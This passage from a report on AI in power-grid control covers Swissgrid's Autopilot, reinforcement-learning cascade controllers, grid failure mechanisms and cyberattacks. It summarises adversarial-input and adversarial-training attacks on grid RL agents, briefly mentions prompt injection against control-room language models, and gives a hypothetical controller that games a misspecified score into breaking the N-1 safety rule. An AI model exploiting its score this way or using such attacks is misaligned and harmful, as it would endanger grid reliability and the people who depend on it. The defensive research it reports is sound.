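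The Autopilot controls only part of how the Swiss grid is balanced. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* distinguishes manual reserve, which comes from plants that an operator orders up or down, from automatic reserve, which secondary control draws on. Swissgrid uses manual reserve first and saves automatic reserve for critical situations. The Autopilot thus seems mainly to have taken over a decision that operators used to make by hand, and Swissgrid does not describe it as a replacement for the secondary controller.

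Suppose the Autopilot predicts a shortage of 400 MW and orders 400 MW of extra output, but the shortage never comes. Switzerland then exports 400 MW more than scheduled, its area control error turns positive, and secondary control lowers the output of other plants. The mistake costs money and uses up automatic reserve. If the mistaken order exceeded that reserve, the neighbours' droop control would absorb the rest while Swiss operators corrected the mistake. The potential severity depends on how many megawatts the Autopilot may activate at once, which neither Steiner nor Swissgrid's project description states.

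Swissgrid's main procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. Swissgrid (2026) attributes the fall mainly to better procurement processes and the Autopilot together, but Swissinfo puts the software's contribution at €20 million, about a tenth of the fall. Less public information is available about how the Autopilot performs in unusual conditions. Swissgrid calls its use so far a successful "pilot application", and the agenda in Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) includes a talk titled "Optimizer under Stress".

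### Power plants and buildings

Closed-loop AI also operates inside individual power plants. The head of Dubai's electricity and water utility said in a speech that the utility had launched an AI controller in 2025 for gas turbines at its Jebel Ali complex (Saseendran, 2026, *Dubai's DEWA to deploy world's first AI virtual engineer for power network*). The utility says the controller runs turbines autonomously, though no independent test supports this claim. The N-1 rule would cover the loss of one turbine, but not necessarily the failure of several from a common cause.

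Closed-loop control is normal on the demand side because people don't want to approve every thermostat change. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes two applications that are starting to be used. One continuously adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, and the other moves consumption to cheaper hours. In RAND's model of a very cold week in Europe, adjusting heating and cooling more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10 percent. Moving consumption hardly changed prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. These modelled results do not measure how much demand such software controls today.

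Aggregators, companies that control many small batteries, solar plants or loads as one resource, use similar tools. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning for tasks that include demand response and aggregating small resources, but it gives no capacity figures. A program that trades a battery's output on the market has a different role from one that controls the battery's response to grid frequency.

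### American research programmes

The US Department of Energy is funding more ambitious tools through its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science and technology. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the programme funds AI that would help manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time. The grants pay for research and do not put AI in control of any equipment.

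Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services are testing AI tools in the laboratory's operations centre in support of the Genesis Mission, AZoM reports. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can produce false statements, so the partners are looking at "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine learned patterns with explicit knowledge such as the physics of power flow. Possible uses include choosing which lines to switch off during a wildfire and keeping power flowing in a hurricane.

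PNNL's Todd Hay wants such tools to sort information so that a human can make an informed decision. He also points out that humans cannot keep up with data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of milliseconds. Handling those changes requires automatic equipment rather than advice.

Choi and colleagues present another research system, eGridGPT, which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory is developing for control rooms. They explore how it could work with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

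### How a reinforcement-learning controller works

Researchers often use reinforcement learning to train software to act in an emergency. The program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. This would be unsafe on a real grid, so researchers train the program in a simulator.

The French TSO, RTE, did much to establish the field through a series of public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, which it started in 2019. It later built the open-source simulator Grid2Op for them. Competitors' programs had to keep a simulated grid running as demand changed and lines failed, largely by changing the connections within substations. A later edition also rewarded programs for warning a human operator before they lost control of the grid.

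In *Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2025) built a more specialised controller on top of Grid2Op to try to stop cascades, in which each disconnection causes further ones. The controller uses an influence graph, a map of which failures tend to lead to which others. Earlier versions used only the latest group of failures, whereas this one takes all previous line failures into account.

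For each line, the controller receives one number showing whether the line is connected and another showing what share of its capacity it carries. A test grid with 20 lines gives it 40 numbers.

At each step, the controller can disconnect one line or do nothing, which gives it 21 options on the same grid. Disconnecting a healthy line can help by blocking the path along which overloads spread. The controller cannot start a power station, shed load or reconnect a line.

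**How it is scored.** After each step it receives

score = − 1 − 100 × F − α × D − 100 × (1 − e^(−0.01N)) − L

The first term applies only while the cascade continues. F is 1 if the power flow equations have no solution, which the simulator treats as a system failure, and D is 1 if the controller disconnected a line. The penalty α is below 0.99, N is the number of new line failures, and L is the share of the remaining load that the grid lost in this step. If three lines fail and the grid loses 10 percent of its remaining load while the controller does nothing, the score is −1 − 2.96 − 0.10 = −4.06.

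In this example, one failed line lowers the score by about 1 point, while the loss of half of all demand lowers it by only 0.5. Zhou and colleagues chose the formula to keep the terms close in weight, but customers would hardly accept that the failed line is worse. Because a controller learns to improve its score, it protects customers only as far as the score reflects their interests.

The simulator starts each cascade with a snapshot of demand and generation and a few failed lines. It calculates the flows, applies the controller's action and calculates the flows again. Lines loaded to 150 percent of capacity or more always disconnect. Below that, the probability that an overloaded line disconnects is twice its overload, so a line at 120 percent has a 40 percent chance of disconnecting. The process repeats until no line is overloaded or the flow equations have no solution.

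A neural network turns the observations into a probability for each action. After a batch of simulated steps, the training program makes actions that led to better scores than expected more likely, and actions that led to worse scores less likely. The method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much each update can gain from changing a probability, so that a few lucky results do not distort the network.

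Zhou and colleagues changed this method in two ways. They first trained the network to take no action by default, because an untrained network would disconnect lines at random. They also blocked attempts to disconnect lines that were already out. The modified method learned faster than the standard one on the larger of their two test grids. Training ran on a single workstation and took 600,000 steps for the larger grid and 60,000 for the smaller one.

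Once trained, the network no longer needs to search. It takes in the current line data and returns an action almost at once. Zhou and colleagues suggest it could recommend actions to operators, with a fast conventional simulation to check each one for unexpected effects.

### What learned emergency control has achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested their controller on standard grids with 14 and 118 nodes, with 1,000 random cascades on each. Each cascade began with the loss of one or two lines on the smaller grid and two to four on the larger one. On the 118-node grid, the controller clearly reduced the number of failed lines and successive rounds of failure. It reduced load shedding only slightly, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the low weight of lost load in the score. They present the gains as curves and give no overall percentage.

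The controller most often chose to do nothing, and most of its disconnections involved a small group of lines. The second result may be more useful in practice, because operators could watch those lines more closely, or install conventional automatic devices on them, without giving any authority to a neural network.

The controller goes further than some earlier designs. Zhou and colleagues cite one that based its load-shedding decisions on a heavily simplified description of the grid, and another that disconnected lines but assumed fixed demand and generation. They trained their own controller on varying demand, but the data covered only one week and so included no change of season. They also tested it with the same model of cascades they had used to train it, so the test would not reveal a problem if real lines fail in ways the model leaves out.

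The control-room model of the Western Interconnection also has about 135 times as many nodes as the larger test grid. The controller relies on intervals of 10 to 20 minutes between rounds of failure, which Zhou and colleagues take from historical outage data. In Spain in April 2025, however, only 24 seconds passed between the loss of generation in Granada and the separation from France and Morocco. A neural network could respond within that time, but this one receives no voltage data and cannot switch a reactor, so it could not have stopped that collapse.

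### How much grids depend on AI

Regulators are only beginning to find out how widely utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit an inventory of every AI system in their operations within 60 days. According to Utility Dive, the commission warned of a "growing dependency" and listed risks including false outputs, wrong configuration, cyberattacks and brittleness. It also wants to see the utilities' rules for using AI.

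Most known uses of AI in New York's grid have little to do with real-time control. They include predicting outages, analysing drone images of trees near power lines, inspecting equipment and serving customers. The order defines AI very broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, which could include conventional dispatch programs. The number of systems in the inventories will therefore be a poor measure of the risk unless the utilities also report what each system may do without approval.

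No investigation appears to have publicly attributed a blackout to an AI controller. In its account of the Iberian blackout, for example, ENTSO-E points to voltage control, protection settings and manual switching. This record is only partly reassuring, because few AI systems have had the authority to cause a blackout. Investigators might also struggle to recognise a blackout that an AI system had caused. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

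Where grid operators depend on AI, it is mainly for tasks that allow minutes or hours, namely forecasting, planning switching actions and buying balancing energy. TenneT's operators could work without GridOptions but would need more redispatch, and Swissgrid's operators chose balancing energy themselves until 2025. Relays, inertia and droop control, which act in the first seconds after a fault, work without any of the AI systems described here. Secondary control in Continental Europe still follows the conventional algorithm that the European Commission prescribes.

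Device fleets are harder to assess because aggregators may control large amounts of power outside any TSO's control room, and public evidence rarely shows how much of that power responds to machine-learning software. Among the TSOs, Swissgrid has announced the clearest next step, which is to turn the Autopilot into a family of products that would automate further parts of the balancing process.

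## How an AI controller can destabilise a grid without an attacker

An AI controller can harm a grid even when its hardware works and nobody has tampered with it. It may receive an incorrect measurement, encounter conditions its training didn't cover, act on old data, rely on an outdated model of the grid, or share a bad setting with thousands of other devices. The real events described below all involved conventional automation, not machine learning, so they show how a grid reacts to a faulty controller but not how often a machine-learning controller would develop the same faults.

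### A frozen measurement

Secondary control depends on accurate readings of the power that crosses an area's borders. At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecommunication line failed between the substations of St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. It had carried readings from four cross-border power lines to a control centre of TenneT Germany. The readings froze at their last correct value, a total export to Austria of 723 MW, according to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019).

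The real flow kept changing. German wind output fell from 34 GW to 4 GW, and the export on the four lines turned into an import of up to 330 MW. At worst, the controller was using a figure of 723 MW of exports while the lines were importing 330 MW, an error of 1,053 MW.

The effect on the grid follows from the formula for the area control error, ACE = ΔP + K × Δf. Suppose TenneT's real exports match the schedule and frequency is exactly 50 Hz. The true error is zero, but the frozen reading makes the computed error +1,053 MW, which looks like surplus generation. The controller orders plants to cut output by 1,053 MW. Real exports are now too low, but the computed error is back at zero, so the controller leaves the shortage in place. The resulting fall in frequency does not correct the mistake, because the area's droop response and the term K × Δf cancel out.

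The whole synchronous area responded with about 27,000 MW per hertz at the time, so a lasting shortage of 1,053 MW would lower frequency by only 0.039 Hz. The shortage became serious because it coincided with a routine frequency swing. Frequency often swings when the hour changes, as power stations and cross-border trades move to new schedules. At 21:02 on 10 January, such a swing took frequency down to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation in Continental Europe since 2006. The French operator's automatic scheme disconnected about 1.7 GW of industrial load. Nearly all of the droop reserve was in use, and ENTSO-E concluded that the grid could not have withstood another large disturbance without further measures such as load shedding.

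The frozen reading was only part of the cause. ENTSO-E estimates that the lasting deviation was about 0.06 Hz at that moment, and the 1,053 MW would explain roughly two-thirds of it. Either other imbalances contributed or the area responded less strongly than usual. Without the false reading, frequency would still have dropped to about 49.85 Hz.

TenneT took 44 hours to find the fault. Its controller was supposed to receive two separate readings for each line, but the equipment sent it two copies of one reading, so the two agreed. TenneT's staff phoned neighbouring operators to compare values, but they used readings from other sensors, which were correct.

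The German and Swiss operators who monitor the area's frequency noticed a better clue in the sum of all the area control errors. One area's excess exports are another's excess imports, so these cancel out and only the frequency terms should remain. With the frequency 0.03 Hz below target, the sum should have been about −810 MW, but it was positive. Somebody's data had to be wrong, although the operators could not tell from the sum whose.

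ENTSO-E calls the duplicated reading a "single point of failure", but an error in it could only corrupt the controller's input, not black out the continent by itself. European operators have since introduced measures to prevent and detect such errors. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* describes these deviations as usually small and no threat by themselves, but says they could be harmful when combined with a large outage or an hourly frequency swing.

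A learned controller with the same input and the same target would have made the same mistake. It could do better if it also used the correct readings that TenneT's state estimator was already receiving, but it would have to be trained on cases where readings conflict. An attacker could also forge an incorrect reading.

### Conditions and limits missing from training

A learned controller can go wrong even with perfect measurements if operating conditions differ from those in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

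Suppose a power line produces 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr, the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 100 × (P / 1,000)² MVAr when it carries P megawatts. The numbers are invented, but the shape of the relationship is realistic. The line supplies a net 36 MVAr to the grid at 800 MW and draws a net 44 MVAr at 1,200 MW. A model trained only on flows between 800 and 1,200 MW could fit the data quite well with a straight line.

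Suppose the flow drops to 100 MW on a sunny Sunday. The straight line predicts a surplus of 176 MVAr, but the real surplus is 99 MVAr. A controller that relied on this model would connect enough reactors to absorb 77 MVAr more than the real surplus, and the same error on ten lines would total 770 MVAr. Voltage could then fall too low. A neural network can fit the curve more closely than a straight line within its training range, but the training data do not constrain its predictions outside that range.

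More varied training data would help with this problem, but it would not fix a badly chosen score. Suppose a reinforcement-learning controller earns points for cutting costs and loses points for every overloaded line, and the simulator never disconnects a line. Two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. The controller learns to send 900 MW through each, because this cuts costs and overloads neither. If lightning disconnects one line on the real grid, the other has to carry all 1,800 MW, and its relay disconnects it too.

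This controller maximised its score correctly, but the score left out the N-1 rule. Its designers could add a penalty for breaking the rule, but this would work only if the penalty outweighed the savings. They would have to do the same for every other limit that matters, including voltage, reserves and the speed at which plants can change output. The score that Zhou and colleagues gave their cascade controller shows how hard it is to set these weights.

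The nearest real event is the 2025 Iberian blackout. Conventional control rules, such as the fixed power factor of many Spanish renewable plants, did not suit the grid conditions at the time.

### Delay

A controller can also destabilise a grid with correct data if the data are old. A simple equation describes the problem:

dx/dt = −K × x(t − T)

Here x is the deviation from a target, such as the target frequency, K is the strength of the controller's reaction, and T is the total delay between a measurement and the plants' response. Without delay, the deviation shrinks smoothly whatever the value of K, but a delay causes the controller to keep correcting a deviation after it has gone.

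At the limit of stability, the deviation keeps swinging at a constant size. If x = cos(ωt), the left side of the equation is −ω × sin(ωt) and the right side is −K × cos(ωt − ωT). The two sides match when ω = K and the delay is a quarter of a cycle (ωT = π/2), so the limit is K × T = π/2, or about 1.57. Swings die out below this value and grow above it.

With K = 0.5 per second, the longest tolerable delay is 3.14 seconds. The table shows what happens if frequency has been 0.10 Hz too high for some time and the controller then starts to act.

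| Delay | K × T | First swing past the target | Next swing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.0 | 0.05 Hz too low after 4 seconds | 0.02 Hz too high after about 9 seconds | Swings die out |
| 4 seconds | 2.0 | 0.15 Hz too low after 6 seconds | 0.21 Hz too high after about 14 seconds | Swings grow |

With the 4-second delay, frequency reaches its target after 2 seconds, but the controller's data still show frequency 0.10 Hz too high, so the controller keeps pushing it down. Frequency stops falling only at 6 seconds, when the delayed data show that it has reached the target. By then it is further below the target than it was above it at the start.

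On a real grid, droop control and customers' motors damp the swings, and plants can raise or lower their output only so far. Large swings can also make relays disconnect plants, which the equation leaves out.

Conventional secondary control avoids the problem by reacting slowly. With K = 0.01 per second, the loop would tolerate a delay of more than two and a half minutes. Choi and colleagues report refresh times of up to 10 seconds for US control rooms. A central controller using data that old would have to keep K below about 0.16 per second.

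A neural network's speed does not solve this, because much of the delay comes from collecting data and waiting for plants to respond. Training can make the problem worse. In a simulator without delay, every value of K is stable and a higher one removes deviations faster, so a controller rewarded for quick correction will learn to use a high K, which could be unstable on the real grid. Engineers can include realistic delays in the simulator, but they also need to cover the longer delays that occur when communications are failing.

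The real-world evidence that delay can cause growing swings is weaker than the evidence for the frozen measurement. POWER Magazine reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, has observed "significant oscillations that occur in seconds" among large electricity users, but oscillations can have causes other than delay. The frozen reading of January 2019 was an extreme case of old data, but it produced a steady error and no growing swing.

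### An outdated model of the grid

Some automatic schemes depend on a built-in description of how the grid's lines connect. If engineers change the lines but not the description, the scheme may respond wrongly to the next fault. Such a mismatch contributed to the blackout of Argentina and Uruguay on 16 June 2019.

Large hydroelectric plants in Argentina's north-east supply the Buenos Aires area over long high-voltage lines. If one of these lines fails, the plants may suddenly generate more power than the remaining lines can carry and fall out of step with the rest of the grid. An automatic scheme called DAG prevents this by disconnecting some generators. It can act within 200 milliseconds, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Transmission Failure Causes Nationwide Blackout in Argentina*.

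On 18 April 2019 the transmission company Transener took one of two parallel lines out of service to move a tower, and it built a bypass to keep supplying the town of Campana. Transener did not reprogram the scheme, whose logic still assumed that both lines were in service, as Argentina's energy secretary, Gustavo Lopetegui, explained in Senado de la Nación's *Reunión de la Comisión de Minería, Energía y Combustibles* (2019), the transcript of a Senate hearing. The mistake had no visible effect for 59 days. Then, on a Sunday morning, the second line failed. Lopetegui (2019), in *Acerca del evento eléctrico del 16 de junio*, gave this sequence:

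- at 07:06:24, a short circuit disconnected the line;
- at 07:06:25, the scheme should have disconnected 1,200 MW of generation, but its signal never reached the generators;
- at 07:06:26, two large hydroelectric plants lost synchronism, and the north-east separated together with Uruguay, which cost the rest of Argentina 3,200 MW;
- by 07:06:30, distribution companies and large users had shed 1,500 MW less than planned;
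- by 07:06:36, several power stations had disconnected too early, which removed another 1,500 MW;
- at 07:06:54, the remaining generators disconnected to protect themselves.

The blackout affected about 44 million people in Argentina and 3.4 million in Uruguay and lasted 14 hours, according to Buenos Aires Times' *Government blames firm's 'faulty reprogramming' for June 16 black-out* (2019).

The short circuit was ordinary, since Argentina's highest-voltage lines have about 60 faults a year. The line was not overloaded either. Lopetegui showed that its current had stayed below the safety limit throughout the preceding weeks. But total demand was only about 13,200 MW that morning, so the 3,200 MW from the north-east made up a large share of supply.

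Lopetegui told the senators that the rest of Argentina would have avoided a total blackout if its later defences had worked, though it would still have had to cut about 40 percent of demand. Specialists from the National University of La Plata reached the same conclusion. Preliminary findings attributed the later failures to 69 of 74 distribution companies, which shed too little load, and to about five of 105 large generating units. Transener admitted its error. El Heraldo's *Apagón masivo* reports that the national regulator later sanctioned the company and moved ahead with proceedings against 300 distributors and large users.

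The outdated scheme turned an ordinary fault into a large one, but the whole country lost power only because other companies' equipment also failed. An AI controller with an outdated model could worsen a fault in the same way, and it might be harder to update. Transener's engineers could have corrected the scheme by changing its programmed settings, whereas a neural network trained on one layout may have no setting that represents a particular line. Its engineers would have to retrain and retest it, unless they had designed it to take the current layout as an input. In that case, the input would have to be correct every time a crew moved a tower or replaced a transformer, and Lopetegui described such changes as constant.

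### Many devices with one setting

Around 2005, German rules began to require small generators on the low-voltage grid to switch off immediately if frequency rose to 50.2 Hz. Solar power was negligible at the time, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. The rule made sense for a single unit, because high frequency means supply exceeds demand.

By 2011 the same rule covered enough panels to endanger the European grid. On a sunny day, about 9 GW of German solar capacity could have switched off at the same instant, while Europe held only 3 GW in reserve, according to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*. The gap would have been somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because droop control would already have lowered power plants' output by 3 GW when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. The plants could have restored that output and added another 3 GW, but the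 grid would still have been 3 GW short, not counting any help from customers' motors.

Germany identified the danger before it caused a blackout, but fixing it was slow. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a presentation by the German grid technical body FNN, estimated that about 315,000 solar systems needed new settings, at a cost of €65–175 million. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems well above 100 kW. The study projected that the work would take about three years.

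The proposed remedies were to have some inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rose and others switch off at different frequencies, so that they no longer all acted together. pv Europe reports that solar systems above 10 kW installed before 2012 now have new settings, and that newer inverters reduce their output gradually.

A second shared setting was potentially worse. If frequency had fallen to 49.5 Hz, small plants with a total capacity of 27 GW would have switched off automatically, according to BMWi. The grid would have lost their output when it was already short of power. In December 2014 the German cabinet adopted an amendment that required the operators of about 21,000 plants to change their settings.

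Data centres have shown the same behaviour on the demand side, in real events. On 10 July 2024 a lightning arrester, a device that protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the US part of the Eastern Interconnection (POWER Magazine). Six successive faults followed, and data centres dropped about 1,500 MW of load almost simultaneously. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls the data centres' approach to protection "3 strikes you're out". Under such a rule, a facility stays connected through a few voltage disturbances but disconnects if they keep recurring. Many facilities with the same rule will therefore disconnect together when they experience the same disturbances.

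The grid withstood the event easily. The sudden drop in load raised voltage and pushed frequency to 60.047 Hz, less than 0.1% above normal. NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* notes that grid planners have traditionally prepared for large losses of generation rather than load.

Another 1,500 MW of load dropped off the grid in the same region on 17 February 2025. The largest such event PJM has experienced came on 22 July 2026. PJM lowered generation and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 allowed by NERC's standards. "These data centers are too sensitive", said Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee. Six days earlier, the federal regulator FERC had ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026, POWER Magazine reports.

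Fleets of batteries or chargers that run the same learned software could behave similarly. If the software receives the same price or frequency everywhere, it will tend to give every device the same command at the same moment, even though none has malfunctioned.

The German setting appeared in written rules, so experts could add up the affected capacity and see the danger. A neural network may have a similar threshold that nobody chose or wrote down, and engineers would have to find it by testing. But an aggregator can often update its fleet over the internet, which is much faster than sending technicians to 315,000 rooftops. A faulty update could reach the whole fleet just as fast, so a careful aggregator would try each update on a small group of devices first.

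### RAND's model of a partly automated grid

These five mechanisms start with one controller or with many identical ones. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, uses a mathematical game to examine what happens when operators with AI share a grid with operators who have none.

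The players are power producers, who choose how much to generate, and aggregators, who choose how much load to serve. Each player tries to increase its own payoff, but all of them pay a penalty if generation and consumption do not match. Welfare for the whole system is, in essence:

welfare = benefits of consumption − costs of generation − λ × |consumption + losses − generation|

λ is large, so no player can ignore the balance of the grid. In each round, communication failures cut off some players at random, and the program selects one player to make a new choice. Players who are cut off repeat their previous choice. The others, when selected, choose partly at random, with a probability proportional to e^(T × payoff), where T is a fixed number. Better options are more likely, but bad ones remain possible. If there are two options and T × payoff is 5 lower for the worse one, a player will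 choose it about 0.7 percent of the time.

Tapia and colleagues tested four possible advantages of AI, one at a time:

- a wider choice, in which players with AI could pick any level of generation or load, while the others could only pick levels close to their present one;
- faster decisions, in which players with AI got more turns;
- more reliable communications, in which players with AI were half as likely to be cut off;
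- better selection, in which players with AI had a higher T and so chose the best option more often.

They gave AI to between one and twelve producers and the same number of aggregators, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 rounds. Only the wider choice worsened the results. Welfare rose towards its maximum when few players used AI. It rose faster when many did, but in more of the runs it later fell to a much lower level and stayed there.

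Tapia and colleagues attribute the drop to rare bad choices. A player who can take only small steps makes small mistakes, but one with a full range of options can make a very large mistake, which the next player may be unable to offset. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI players to small steps as well, the drops disappeared, although welfare settled somewhat below the level it reached with only a few unrestricted AI players.

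The model supports limiting how far a controller may move in one step, but it is weak evidence about AI itself. The players with AI use no learned model. They follow the same formula as everyone else but have more options. In the original game, every player already had the full range of options, and when Tapia and colleagues reproduced it, many runs dropped to the same low level before they had added any AI. Small steps may therefore explain the result better than whether players have AI.

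Tapia and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested one algorithm in one implementation and could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study they built on. RAND published the work to invite comments, without formal peer review. The game also does not simulate overloaded lines, failing substations or cascading failures. Its results measure welfare, so a drop means a costlier or less balanced system, not a blackout.

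## How a compromised controller or device fleet could cause a blackout

An attacker can cause the same physical failures as a bad measurement or a wrong setting, and can also choose when they happen. An attacker who forged a reading like TenneT's false one of January 2019 could time it to coincide with an hourly frequency swing, or with a moment when reserves were already in use. Grid operators count on independent failures rarely happening together, so they have less protection against a deliberate attack.

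An attacker could take control through the operator's control centre, the data an AI controller relies on, or the service a manufacturer or aggregator uses to manage its devices remotely.

| Where control is taken | What an attacker would gain | How much power is at stake | What still works independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's control centre | The operator's own switching commands, orders to plants and displays | Up to one operator's area | Relays, droop control, neighbouring operators, staff at substations |
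| Data that feed an AI controller | Indirect influence over the controller's decisions | Whatever the controller may change without approval | All of the above, the control room itself, and any measurements the attacker has not altered |
| Remote-access service of a maker or aggregator | Commands or new software for every connected device | Several gigawatts for the largest makers, across borders | Relays and plants that do not run the maker's software, and control rooms, which can call on other plants but cannot cancel the command |

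### Control centres and substations

The best-known attacks on a power grid took place in Ukraine. *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) reconstructs the 2015 attack and describes it as the first documented attack on critical control systems to cause a large-scale blackout. In 2016, an attack on a substation cut power in Kyiv for about an hour, according to the threat analysis *Electric Grid Cyberattack*. The analysis says this attack affected 225,000 people, but other accounts usually give that figure for the 2015 attack.

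Neither blackout was large by continental standards. If 225,000 customers drew an average of 1 kW each, the total loss was 225 MW. Even at five times that average, the loss would have been 1,125 MW, well below the 3,000 MW that Continental Europe's fastest reserves must cover.

In Kyiv, crews restored power by closing the breakers manually, although they could not see the state of the substation on their screens. The attackers had also tried to disable protection relays, which would have made reconnecting the lines dangerous, but that part of the attack failed. The outage was short because crews and relays could still work without the control system.

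An AI controller in the control centre would give an attacker no abilities that the centre did not already have. Somebody who has taken over the centre can already open breakers and order plants up or down. If the centre used closed-loop software such as Swissgrid's Autopilot, the attacker could instead change the software's targets or limits. Operators might take longer to notice, because they would be used to the software issuing commands. To reach beyond one operator's area, the attacker would still need to breach other centres, or software that several of them share.

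### False data and adversarial inputs

An attacker can also make an AI controller do harm by altering the data it receives, without compromising its software or control room. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, but in secondary control a false reading causes a loss of generation only about as large as the error. In a neural network, by contrast, a small change to the inputs can cause a large change in the output.

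Researchers call an input adversarial if someone has altered it to make a model act wrongly. Suppose a controller adds up 31 readings and charges a battery if the sum is above zero. If every reading is wrong by 0.01 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.06. If an attacker moves every reading by 0.01 in the harmful direction, the sum shifts by 0.31. Neural networks have the same weakness, so a controller that copes well with random noise in tests may still fail against deliberate changes.

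Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this on a simulated building with a battery. Their reinforcement-learning agents received 31 inputs, including weather, prices and the battery's charge, which the simulator took from recorded data. In the main tests the attacker could read the agent's parameters and alter its inputs:

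- An attack that aimed for any wrong action changed nearly every decision but had relatively little effect on power consumption, because many of the wrong actions were almost right.
- An attack that aimed for the worst possible action more than tripled consumption, but it distorted the readings so much that it would have been easy to notice.
- A new method, which pushed the agent from charging towards discharging or the reverse, had more than twice the effect of the untargeted attack with similarly small distortions.

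The overall distribution of some altered readings was statistically indistinguishable from that of real ones, but the jumps from one reading to the next were distinguishable, so defenders could look for those. The attack had about three-quarters less effect when the agent chose from a fixed list of charging levels than when it could choose any level. Training the agent against a simulated attacker also helped.

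The experiment covered one building, and the researchers acknowledge that a blackout would take a large-scale attack. If each home's battery switched from supplying 5 kilowatts to drawing 5, the grid would lose 10 kilowatts per home, so a change of 3,000 megawatts would require 300,000 batteries. An attacker would be unlikely to forge the data for each home separately, so a false price or frequency signal that reached the whole fleet would be a greater danger.

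In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), Pan, Lee and colleagues attacked AI agents that run a whole simulated grid. The agents came from the 2020 editions of the competition Learning to Run a Power Network. They are now mainly of historical interest, but the study shows well how such a test works.

Pan and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to disconnect lines. Its score was high when the grid agent's was low. It could disconnect a line only once every 50 five-minute steps, and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers used a 14-node grid and a larger one with 36 substations and 59 lines. The table converts their average number of steps before a blackout into hours. A run on the larger grid ended after 72 hours if no blackout occurred.

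| Agent and grid | No attack | Random disconnections | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST agent, 14 nodes | 68 hours | 29 hours | 13 hours |
| KAIST agent, 36 substations | 62 hours | 4.6 hours | 2.9 hours |
| PARL agent, 36 substations | 72 hours | 8.7 hours | 0.6 hours |

Both agents had won their competitions. In most runs the trained adversary needed only one disconnection to cause a blackout.

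An adversary trained against one agent also worked against others. The one trained on the KAIST agent cut the average survival of the NANYANG agent, which had come third in its competition, from 38 hours to 8. Pan and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent's code secret is not enough to protect it. An adversary trained on a weak agent was less effective, reducing the KAIST agent's survival only from 66 hours to 37.

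Pan and colleagues then retrained the KAIST agent while the adversary attacked it. Its average survival time under attack rose from 4 hours to 28, but this was still far short of 72 hours, so the retrained agent often failed under attack. It also became better at ordinary operation and had no blackouts in its ten test runs without an attack.

The adversary in these experiments disconnected lines but never touched the agent or its data, so the results are not evidence that somebody can hijack a grid AI. A real attacker who can disconnect lines already has access to the breakers. On the larger grid, random disconnections alone cut the KAIST agent's survival from 62 hours to under 5, so a large part of the problem was that the agent could not cope with losing lines at all. The simulated grid was also fragile. Disconnecting some lines caused an immediate blackout, and the researchers had to exclude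 those lines from the attack. A real grid that met the N-1 rule should have no such lines.

More recent work also treats language models as targets. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) warns of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. In a control room, this could cause an advisory tool to recommend a harmful action, but an operator would still have to carry it out. Saman Zonouz, whose laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems, does not expect anyone to build an AI that cannot fail. In Georgia Tech's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026), he argues for a grid that keeps operating safely when its AI is compromised.

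### Thirty farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes the attacks as purely destructive. At the farms, the attackers disabled the equipment that connects each site with its distribution operator. The operators could no longer control the farms remotely, but the farms kept supplying power to the grid.

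At the large heat plant, security software blocked a program that would have wiped the company's data. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 residents, the steam turbine stopped, but the staff reacted quickly, the outage was short and the heat supply continued, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska has linked the attackers to Russia's security service FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence.

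The attackers had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time. Its report also says that the attackers disabled protection and control relays at two sites. Even a relay that operates independently of a distant control centre may be within reach of someone who has entered its substation's network.

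### Remote access to inverters

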